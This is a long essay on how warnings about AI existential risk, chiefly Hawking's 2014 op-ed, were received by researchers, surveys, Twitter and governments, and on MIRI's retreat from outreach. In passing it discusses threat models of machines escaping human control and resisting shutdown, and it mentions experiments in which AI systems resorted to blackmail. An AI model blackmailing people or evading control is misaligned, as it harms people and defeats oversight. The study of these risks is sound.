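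In his 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote that he did not expect AI to threaten humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and that too much attention to an "AI apocalypse" could distract policymakers from the harm AI was already doing. Calo did not build AI, but the question of how policymakers should spend their time was within his field.

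These remarks combine the complaints that physicists and entrepreneurs lack the relevant knowledge, that AI researchers disagree with them, and that their warnings do harm. Each could be true even if the others were false. For example, Hawking could have been right without knowing anything about AI, and AI researchers could have agreed with him but preferred that he not speak publicly.

### What a physicist would need to know

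Hawking was what the sociologist Vassilis Galanos calls an "expanding expert", someone with proven expertise in one field who speaks with authority in another. How much that matters depends on which premise is in question.

Hawking's training did cover the op-ed's premise about physical law. Whether a machine will sacrifice what its goal leaves out is a question about optimisation, and an economist can check Russell's reasoning on it without having trained a neural network. Whether to spend money now on a danger that may be fifty years away is a policy question, and roboticists have no special authority on it.

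The remaining premises are about how close present systems are to general intelligence, whether machines could improve themselves, and whether they could defeat people who tried to stop them. Brooks knew far more than Hawking about the state of present systems. His Roomba detects stairs with triply redundant methods and circles a spot until it no longer detects dirt rattling in the air flow, but it has no concept of people or houses. Someone who has spent years getting a machine to do that much has good reason to be wary of talk about machines outwitting political leaders.

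Brooks also explained the outsiders' mistake, using an idea from the title of his earlier essay on the website Edge, Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence*. When a person does something very well, we rightly assume a wider competence. A champion at the board game Go can probably also learn chess, explain a move and find their way to a tournament. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean and Chinese champions but could do none of these things, yet people who saw it win concluded that it could do just about anything.

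Brooks's expertise was in what machines could do at the time, but his forecasts went much further. He wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years, and that with spectacular luck there might be AI "with the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty. He cited a MIRI report on 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts had made similar predictions, and a great many in both groups had put it 15 to 25 years away. Brooks reasonably concluded that nobody knows, but that applies to his own forecast too. If AI experts' forecasts are no better than other people's, Hawking's lack of experience in robotics matters little to the question of timing.

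Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, argued in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014, that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting. A review of more than a thousand technology forecasts had found that models and trend analyses tended to do better than expert opinion. But he admitted that those methods were of little use for predicting human-level AI, because it depends on breakthroughs in algorithms that trend lines don't show. He concluded that people should distrust confident claims in both directions.

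Brooks and Ng were both arguing against the idea that a machine might turn evil, which is not what Russell feared. Brooks thought such a machine would need an intent to do harm, and he was right that the learning systems of 2014 had no intentions. But Hawking's example of the flooded anthill shows that harm can occur without ill will. Brooks also thought a machine would have to understand people deeply to outwit them, and that requirement applies to Russell's argument too. Whether and when machines will be able to do that is a question about AI.

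Later scholars have doubted that technical knowledge can settle the matter. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) traced disagreements over whether AI will transform society to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology usually follows over the long run. They think the debate needs a wider notion of expertise, but accept that some questions, such as whether present methods can keep scaling, are technical enough for the public to defer to specialists.

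### What AI researchers said when asked

AI researchers disagreed about the danger long before Hawking spoke. In the early 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

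Müller and Bostrom ran the survey that both sides later fought over, and described it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They collected the answers in 2012 and 2013, before the op-ed, so Hawking cannot have influenced the results. They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which might have put some people off, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine existed. Then they told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point, and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "existential catastrophe".

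The 549 people they invited came from four groups:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of "on balance bad" | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
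| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three (31 per cent in their survey). But about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted. The most cited authors, who best fit Brooks's idea of people who know, put that chance at 21 per cent and the chance of a good outcome at 60 per cent.

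The 29 highly cited researchers who replied may not be typical. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire", and other sceptics may have ignored it. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most cited group, and three then answered. The two from the most cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did, but Müller and Bostrom say that not much can be concluded from so few replies.

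An average of 8 per cent can also come from widely differing answers. The average would be the same if 25 of the 29 had said 2 per cent and the other four 45 per cent. The survey is good evidence that some eminent AI researchers took the danger seriously before 2014, but poor evidence of how many did.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom's survey had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he had the AAAI send an anonymous question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom the society honours for sustained contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The 80 Fellows who replied (41 per cent) answered as follows:

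- In the next 10 years: none
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- Never: 25 per cent

That September, in MIT Technology Review, Etzioni reported the results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5 per cent of the Fellows appeared to agree with him.

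Russell, one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", wrote a reply in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had asked the Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would threaten humanity. Three-quarters of the Fellows had said it would come, so an opponent could have used the same numbers for a headline about experts who think superintelligence is inevitable.

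They also said the results matched the earlier survey. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become even 50 per cent likely, so it was no surprise that most Fellows expected superintelligence to take longer than that. The Future of Humanity Institute noted that the two had compared the surveys in more detail and found them similar.

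Dafoe and Russell's main complaint was that Etzioni had not addressed the argument for concern about AI, which did not depend on superintelligence being close. Bostrom thought the researchers in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates, and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. Both argued that the safety research would take a long time. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the research takes 40, researchers who start when it is 25 years away will finish 15 years late. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is more than 25 years away.

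The same calculation is an answer to Ng's joke about Mars if there is useful work to do now. Ng doubted that there was, which was reasonable in early 2015. The off-switch game, which Russell and his colleagues published the next year, was an early example of what such work could look like, though it applied to an idealised robot and not to any system Baidu was building.

Dafoe and Russell overstated one point. They wrote that more than half of the most cited authors saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a result that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That finding is significant, but their headline was about existential risk, and a world with mass unemployment might count as bad on balance without threatening human survival.

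Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that claims about risk should rest on data, and said the rest of the disagreement would be resolved over time. He did not dispute the point about his question. In an interview with Inverse, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years, so by then he and Russell disagreed mainly about urgency.

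### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged as Slate Star Codex, had already tried to answer the claim that real AI researchers were not worried. In May 2015 he complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, especially Ng and LeCun, and published his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. It names twelve people, including Russell, Omohundro, Moravec, Turing and Good. Less familiar names include David McAllester, who had chaired the discussion of long-term control at the AAAI panel and called an intelligence explosion an "incredibly dangerous scenario", and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), had warned that people who make superintelligent slaves will have "superintelligent adversaries".

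Alexander's list refutes the claim that nobody who understood AI was worried, but it doesn't show that many were, because he went looking for them. He also included anyone who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or an approaching singularity, and people can expect a singularity without fearing it. Moravec and Good, for example, had welcomed the machines they predicted. Perhaps half of the twelve people listed were plainly warning of danger.

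Alexander's remark about credentials has held up better than the list. He wrote that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Gates said they did, people objected that a few academics and businessmen might believe in it, but "never real experts in the field".

A reader then objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to become AI researchers, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to study Mars. Alexander answered that if outsiders are too ignorant to trust and insiders too biased, "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader replied that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. This is logically correct, but anyone who takes that view can't cite authorities on the other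 side either, and has to examine the argument itself. Alexander's charge is also fair only against a person who raised both objections, as he was careful to say, because different critics with different standards can be mistaken for one critic who keeps changing his mind.

He thought the two camps largely agreed on what to do. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted to ban research. He quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. The people he quoted in 2015 probably did largely agree, although he admitted to seeing less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers understood the worry about a sudden takeoff.

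### Hype, fear and distraction

LeCun's fear for the field had some basis in its history. AI has gone through several "winters", when funders lost patience and cut budgets. In a passage from the Spectrum interview, reprinted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he blamed them on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver". A warning that machines may soon outsmart everybody also leads the public to expect extremely capable machines soon. If they don't arrive, people could be as disappointed as if a salesman had promised such machines.

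Whatever the warnings did to AI's reputation, they did not bring on an AI winter. Students crowded into courses such as Russell's at Berkeley, and in February 2026 Fortune described investors as pouring billions of dollars into humanoid robots.

Some people in the industry worried about public fear. At the MIT event where Brooks spoke in July 2017, Gil Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, objected to needlessly stoking fears of a dystopian future, and Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics promised that "we will always be in charge of our technology". Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes them both. Brady gave no reason for his confidence, and both men worked for companies that Musk's proposed regulation might have affected. In September, John Giannandrea, Google's head of AI, called the leap to superhuman intelligence "unwarranted", according to Slashdot's *Google's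 AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*.

Brooks made a better argument against regulation when he told TechCrunch that a rule has no effect unless it changes something somebody is doing now. He asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change, but Musk had not specified any. Brooks suggested that they talk about regulating self-driving Teslas instead. The objection was awkward for Musk, but it did not apply to the op-ed, which had asked for research rather than rules.

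The claim that the warnings distracted people from more pressing problems is harder to test. Ng thought lost jobs were the bigger worry, and Calo wanted policymakers to deal with present harms. Hawking and his co-authors had themselves raised jobs and autonomous weapons. But scientists cannot choose which of their sentences become headlines, and Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race was bound to get more coverage than anything he said about redistribution. If the warnings did distract anybody, much of the fault lay with the press coverage.

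### Opinion among researchers by 2026

Later surveys reached many more AI researchers than Bostrom's or Etzioni's had, and the forecasts varied considerably. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those contacted for the first time gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also answered a 2016 survey moved their 50 per cent date from 2062 to 2076. Respondents were optimistic overall about AI's effect on humanity.

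The systems that appeared in the next few years changed many minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They put a 50 per cent chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

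By late 2026 those answers were three years old, and the dates in them, which can shift by thirteen years in a single year, may well have shifted again. The answers still show that a large minority of people who understand AI share Hawking's worry, contrary to the claim that they do not, while a majority expect things to go well. The most cited authors had answered in roughly the same way in 2013. Bart Selman is one individual whose view changed. He had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, but in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) he said of the new systems that "we cannot understand their impact".

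Some prominent scientists remain sceptical that AI threatens humanity. Yann LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea was "complete B.S." By then, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks, had come to the opposite view. The three have similar technical knowledge of neural networks, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Hinton has attributed such differences to temperament, and called himself "mildly depressed".

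Brooks is still a sceptic too, though lately about humanoid robots. *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him calling Musk's vision of robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In 2014 he said that a dangerous machine would need dexterous hands or other tools and a deep understanding of people, and that building one would probably take centuries. The blackmail experiments Russell now cites suggest that the understanding came much sooner than Brooks expected, though he could answer that this is performance without competence.

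## How the warnings spread in the press and in government

Critics who said Hawking knew nothing about AI assumed that the public was listening to him. Researchers have since searched Twitter messages and government reports for evidence of what he and the others achieved. They agree that the 2014 warnings got a great deal of attention, but they cannot say how much of it was due to Hawking.

### The change on Twitter

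Neri and Cozman (2020) studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, using the social amplification of risk framework. This framework, which Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed in 1988, tries to explain why public worry about a danger often has little to do with how many people it kills.

The framework treats news of a danger as a signal that scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and neighbours pass on. Any of them can make it stronger or weaker by repeating it, leaving parts out or adding a frightening picture. The public's reaction then has effects of its own, when customers stay away, insurers raise their prices or voters demand a law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it did enormous damage to the American nuclear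 industry. By contrast, few people worry about radon gas seeping into houses, though it causes many deaths from lung cancer.

Neri and Cozman found that on Twitter, the risk of AI came to mean mostly existential risk, an idea that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced this to experts who took public positions, and called them the "real movers of the risk perception of AI" so far, rather than actual disasters or accidents like the one at Three Mile Island.

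Earlier accidents might have given AI a different reputation. In May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading, and in August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed a flood of unintended orders. Neri and Cozman cite reports on both, but neither came to represent the dangers of AI to the public. This may be because extinction is a better subject for a famous speaker than a trading error is. Reporters can describe a crash after it happens, but to cover something that has never happened they have to quote someone who predicts it.

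Research institutes often came before the warnings and helped to produce them. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and CSER both existed before 2014, and FLI's founders organised the op-ed. The warnings then brought the institutes more attention. Neri and Cozman count the founding of new companies and institutes among the later effects of the alarm, but this is true of only some of them.

Twitter's users are also a poor sample of the public, and they may have changed how they talked about AI's dangers without changing how they talked about AI overall. *Tweeting AI* (2018), an analysis of more than two million tweets by over 40,000 people, found that tweets about AI were more positive than was usual for Twitter, and that ordinary users were more positive than experts. Tweets about AI can be mostly positive even when existential risk dominates the tweets about its dangers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000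 tweets about AI are cheerful remarks about new products and the other 100 mention a danger, which in 70 of them is extinction. Existential risk then accounts for most of the tweets about danger but only 7 per cent of the tweets about AI.

### Hawking, Musk or Bostrom

The date that Neri and Cozman found is awkward for anyone who thinks the op-ed changed public opinion by itself. A chronology on a University of Nottingham blog opens its account of 2014 with the op-ed, as many do, but several other things happened in the following months:

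- April and May: Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published the op-ed.
- July: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long philosophical book about how a superintelligent machine might escape control.
- October: Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.
- December: the BBC broadcast its interview with Hawking.
- January 2015: FLI published its open letter on AI research.

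Existential risk seems to have become popular on Twitter at least five months after the op-ed, when Musk and Hawking had both spoken again, which suggests that the op-ed alone was not enough. If "after the fourth quarter" is meant literally, the change began in January 2015, and the open letter could also have contributed. The op-ed may still have mattered indirectly, since it gave reporters a reason to ask Hawking about AI again.

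Musk is the scientists' most serious rival as a public voice on AI risk. In a 2014 interview that Galanos cites, he said he invested in AI to keep an eye on it, not to make money, because there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there". In February 2015 a group at Oxford described AI as a risk more likely to end in extinction than in a lesser harm. Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015), an article on the computer security company's website, cited Musk first for an earlier warning, quoting his phrase "our biggest existential threat".

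In July 2017 Musk also took his warning about AI to politicians in person, at a meeting of American state governors. Journalists then collected the opinions of people who worked on AI. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Etzioni called Musk's obsession a distraction from AI's effect on jobs and weapons. Such criticism gave the warning further publicity, as did Brooks's interview with TechCrunch the same month.

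Bostrom's influence is harder to trace because much of it passed through other people. Galanos thinks the best-selling *Superintelligence* helped establish the idea of AI as an existential threat, but probably few of the people who repeated the idea on Twitter had read the book. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on British news coverage of AI as an existential risk, Horváthová (2025) repeats a report that *Superintelligence* impressed Musk so much that he gave ten million dollars to the Future of Life Institute. She calls the institute Bostrom's, but it was Tegmark's. If the report is right, some of Musk's apparent influence came from Bostrom.

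People at the time did not separate the effects of Musk's comments, Hawking's comments and Bostrom's book on press coverage. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and followed the coverage closely, wrote for the World Economic Forum in December 2014 that the three together had the media "buzzing".

Better data might show whether Musk or Hawking did more to increase tweets about extinction. If Musk's remark was the main cause, these tweets should have jumped in late October and already been common when Hawking spoke on 2 December. If Hawking's was, they should have jumped in December. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the idea spread would require a network analysis of who passed on whose words.

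Each man's share matters because only Hawking was an eminent scientist. People who learned to fear AI from Musk took the warning from a businessman known for cars and rockets.

### What governments did with the warnings

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, chronicled warnings by prestigious people between 2014 and 2018 and traced their impact on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos concluded that AI experts had been largely absent from these debates and recommended that governments include them. Neri and Cozman, who cite Hawking's BBC interview, describe much the same events but say that experts drove the alarm, because they count a cosmologist such as Hawking as an expert and Galanos does not.

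In the doctoral thesis, Galanos quotes Hawking's line that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, then writes that proposals to regulate AI and robotics in 2016 often cited his name. The main proposals of that year cannot have taken the line from him, because he said it on 19 October, nearly five months after the European Parliament's draft and a week after the House of Commons report. If they drew on Hawking, they drew on his earlier statements.

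The clearest trace of the warnings is in a European Parliament draft report. In 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI, mainly to draw up civil law rules, according to the Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. This led to the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft dated 31 May 2016 by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. One of its recitals (clauses that give the reasons for a resolution) said that within a few decades AI might surpass human intellectual capacity, and that if people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control their own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

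The sentence follows the op-ed's argument closely, from machines that surpass people to machines that people cannot control and then to extinction. But it names nobody, and the idea could equally have come from Bostrom's book or Musk's remarks.

Members of the committee then weakened the recital. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a record on a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists an amendment that replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". Another amendment recorded by Parltrack, from October 2016, kept the reference to the survival of the species but put the danger "at some future point". The final version, in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), says that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term but no longer mentions the danger.

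Two years later the Parliament's own research service published an openly sceptical briefing for members, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019). Boucher contrasted AI that helps to diagnose cancer, which already existed, with self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences centuries from now, and called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future".

In Britain the warnings reached Parliament mainly through the institutes. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI in 2016. At its hearing on 24 May, recorded in *Oral evidence* (2016), it published a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. The op-ed had recommended the first three two years earlier, along with MIRI, which did not submit evidence for that hearing.

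The same record counts against Galanos's claim that experts were absent, at least for this inquiry. Stephen Muggleton, an AI researcher, gave evidence to MPs on behalf of the AAAI, the society whose panel had been so sceptical in 2009. The Royal Society and the Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre also sent in evidence.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016. The report cited Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. The Institute welcomed the citation and said the report dealt mainly with jobs, Britain's position in AI, and social, legal and ethical questions. Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said that AI systems still had narrow roles such as recognising voices or playing Go. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted her as saying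 that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field but vital to start scrutinising its consequences. Hawking and his co-authors had not asked for rules either, so her position was fairly close to what they wanted.

The White House published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on the same day the MPs published theirs. Its advisers described the fear of an intelligence explosion and concluded that this fear should have little effect on current policy.

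In April 2018, a month after Hawking's death, a House of Lords committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were out of step with reality, and that the real opportunities and risks were of a "far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". A blogger complained about this in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*. He asked what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and answered by naming Hawking, Musk and Gates. He added that a dozen AI experts had signed a warning alongside Hawking and Musk, so he did not rely on famous names alone.

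Rees, who sat in the Lords, had easier access to politicians than Hawking or Russell. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a meeting held by an informal group of MPs and peers on how to make AI safe. The programme lists Rees with Bostrom, Shahar Avin of CSER, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former White House technology official. Being invited to discuss the subject is a modest kind of influence, but it is better documented than most claims about Hawking's effect on policy.

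Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was not a scientist, but he gave officials one of the most effective warnings of these years. In June 2018 he wrote in The Atlantic that human society was unprepared for AI. AI researchers were scornful, and Etzioni asked whether Kissinger would like "to hear my thoughts about the Vietnam War". But Galanos, drawing on a collection of reactions, notes that the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, took an interest in the article and that Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, recommended it on Twitter. Kissinger later wrote a second article with a computer scientist and a former head of Google. Galanos compares this to Hawking's alliance with Russell, in which a famous outsider also worked with someone who knew the field.

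Between 2014 and 2018, the warnings got superintelligence mentioned in official reports but changed almost no policy. Legislators spent most of their effort on liability, ethics and employment. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had published a study of which jobs computers might take over. Galanos considers it a decisive moment in the debate and notes that governments used its alarming tables to justify regulating AI. The study gave civil servants figures for particular occupations, while Hawking could not give them figures for the risk of extinction. Governments did not take the danger of losing control of AI much more seriously until after 2022.

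### What AI specialists told Galanos

For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many belonged to a robotics centre shared by two universities. Galanos asked what they understood by AI, what they thought of the promises made for it and how they raised money. The interviewees appear under pseudonyms such as Dalia Virtualia and Edmond Intelligendson.

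Most interviewees were uneasy about hype. They said it could harm their research by leading people to expect, or fear, more than they could deliver, but many admitted to exaggerating a little to win grants. Virtualia described a colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Engineers had warned him not to promise speech recognition, which did not yet work on children's voices, but the reviewers wanted him to promise it anyway. Another interviewee, who works on construction, said reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not mention AI.

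The specialists were not responsible for the talk of extinction, but they profited from the excitement around it. Galanos suggests that the warnings may have worked as advertising, and cites a marketing study in which bad publicity increased sales of little-known products. This is possible, but investors had simpler reasons to spend money on AI. In 2012 neural networks became much better at recognising images, and in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players.

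Virtualia dismissed the idea of machines taking control. She said "I don't think most of us have a vision for AI", and that a robot able to help around the house was ambitious enough and nowhere in sight. But Galanos did not ask the specialists to assess Hawking's argument, and 25 people, many from one centre, cannot represent the field. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers stayed out of the public debate. They were busy, their funding depended on the excitement about AI, and few thought that correcting it was their job.

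LeCun gave another reason in an online reply to Kissinger, which Galanos quotes. He said that serious scientists avoid futuristic predictions to protect their credibility. Tegmark had said that worried researchers kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. If both were right, few AI researchers would have been willing to comment on the distant future, whatever they believed, and reporters would have had to ask scientists in other fields, such as cosmology.

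In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos divided the specialists further. Those who built systems from explicit rules and logic remembered earlier collapses in funding and tended to criticise the warnings. Neural network researchers had once avoided the label "AI" because it raised unrealistic expectations, but took it up again when their methods succeeded. Another lecture, *AI hype and experts* (2019), was advertised with the claim that Bostrom's book rested on "suspicious data" about expertise. This probably refers to the survey Bostrom ran with Müller.

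### Testing the messenger

Neither Neri and Cozman nor Galanos could observe what would have happened if somebody less famous had given the same warnings. An experiment could get closer to an answer. Suppose 1,500 people read the same paragraph about uncontrollable machines, attributed to Hawking for a third of them, to Russell for another third, and to an unknown software engineer for the rest. Each reader then estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. If the average is 12 per cent for Hawking, 12 per cent for Russell and 8 per cent for the engineer, a famous or distinguished name raises the estimate by four percentage points, and expertise in AI adds nothing further.

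Such an experiment would still miss part of fame's effect, because participants are given the paragraph to read, whereas in 2014 an editor first had to decide to print the warning. Hawking's name did not persuade The New York Times to publish the op-ed, but it got him a headline in The Independent, which an unknown engineer would not have had. A scientist's prestige could matter a great deal to editors but hardly at all to readers who have already started the article. To measure the effect on editors, a researcher would have to send the same article to newspapers under different names.

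### A public more worried than the experts

If experts had simply taught the public to fear AI, the public might be expected to fear it about as much as they do. Surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2024 found a large gap in the other direction. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, compared the answers of American adults with those of AI experts:

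| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Very or extremely concerned about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

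The gap in concern between experts and the public was widest where ordinary people have most to lose. AI researchers are in demand because of the technology, but it may take the jobs of translators and call-centre workers. Experts and the public were about equally worried about false information, which affects both.

McClain and colleagues asked about daily life, not extinction, so their results cannot show whether the public believes Hawking. People can easily worry about one without worrying about the other. Some AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw a real chance of human extinction and still expected AI to do more good than harm. A researcher like that could truthfully tell Pew that she was more excited than concerned, while a cashier who had never thought about superintelligence could be more concerned than excited because of self-checkout machines.

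The timing does not suggest that Hawking caused the worry either. In Pew's surveys, about four in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2022. The share rose to about half in 2023, five years after Hawking died and a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let millions of people try a capable AI system for themselves. Hawking's warnings may have prepared people to be suspicious, but Pew's figures begin too late to show it.

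## What became of the earlier spokespeople, 2013 to 2022

When Hawking's warnings made headlines in 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had argued much the same case for more than a decade, was hardly visible. It no longer ran its large annual conference, and Yudkowsky was spending much of his time on a Harry Potter novel. MIRI's published plans and yearly reviews show when it withdrew from public outreach and what reasons it gave, so readers can check whether the famous scientists pushed it out.

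### Pushed aside, withdrawn or merely outnumbered

If eminent scientists pushed the earlier spokespeople aside, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and MIRI would have kept seeking publicity after April 2014 but received less of it. Organisers would have stopped inviting them, donors would have given to famous people instead, and someone would probably have complained.

If they withdrew by choice, their own plans should include the decision and the reasons for it. Dates matter because the op-ed cannot have caused a withdrawal that began before it was published.

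The earlier spokespeople may have kept their audience while a larger one formed around Hawking, Musk and Russell. In that case, the number of their readers and donors should have held steady or grown even as their share of the coverage fell. For example, if newspapers printed 50 articles about AI risk in one year and 500 the next, and mentioned Yudkowsky in 20 of them each year, his share would fall from 40 per cent to 4 per cent even though he was mentioned just as often.

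More than one of these explanations can be true. An organisation might choose to stop speaking because it expects nobody to listen once a Cambridge professor has started, which would be both a choice and a kind of displacement.

### MIRI gives up public outreach

Until 2012 the Singularity Summit was MIRI's main way of reaching the public. It regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and past speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Tegmark and the sceptical Rodney Brooks. In mid-2012 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, offered to buy it. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, wrote in its *2013 in Review* that the institute provisionally decided to cut back on outreach when it entered negotiations. He added that it would have kept running the Summit if the university had not bought it.

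That December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it was acquiring the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. Kurzweil was the university's chancellor, so the optimists now owned the "singularity" name. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the word's meaning had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute was founded to study self-improving AI.

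The same month, he told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough of a community to hire researchers from. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

The institute needed a new name, which it announced on 30 January (MIRI, 2013). The stated purpose was to avoid confusion with Singularity University. The institute had also done some market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". On LessWrong, a supporter commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad to lose a word that gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". The institute had recognised the problem with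 its vocabulary more than a year before Hawking and his co-authors wrote about superintelligence without mentioning Kurzweil.

In April 2013 MIRI explained why it would put less effort into outreach (MIRI 2013). It was unsure whether more outreach would achieve much, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge were taking up the work with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". MIRI cited the press coverage of CSER in November 2012 as an example.

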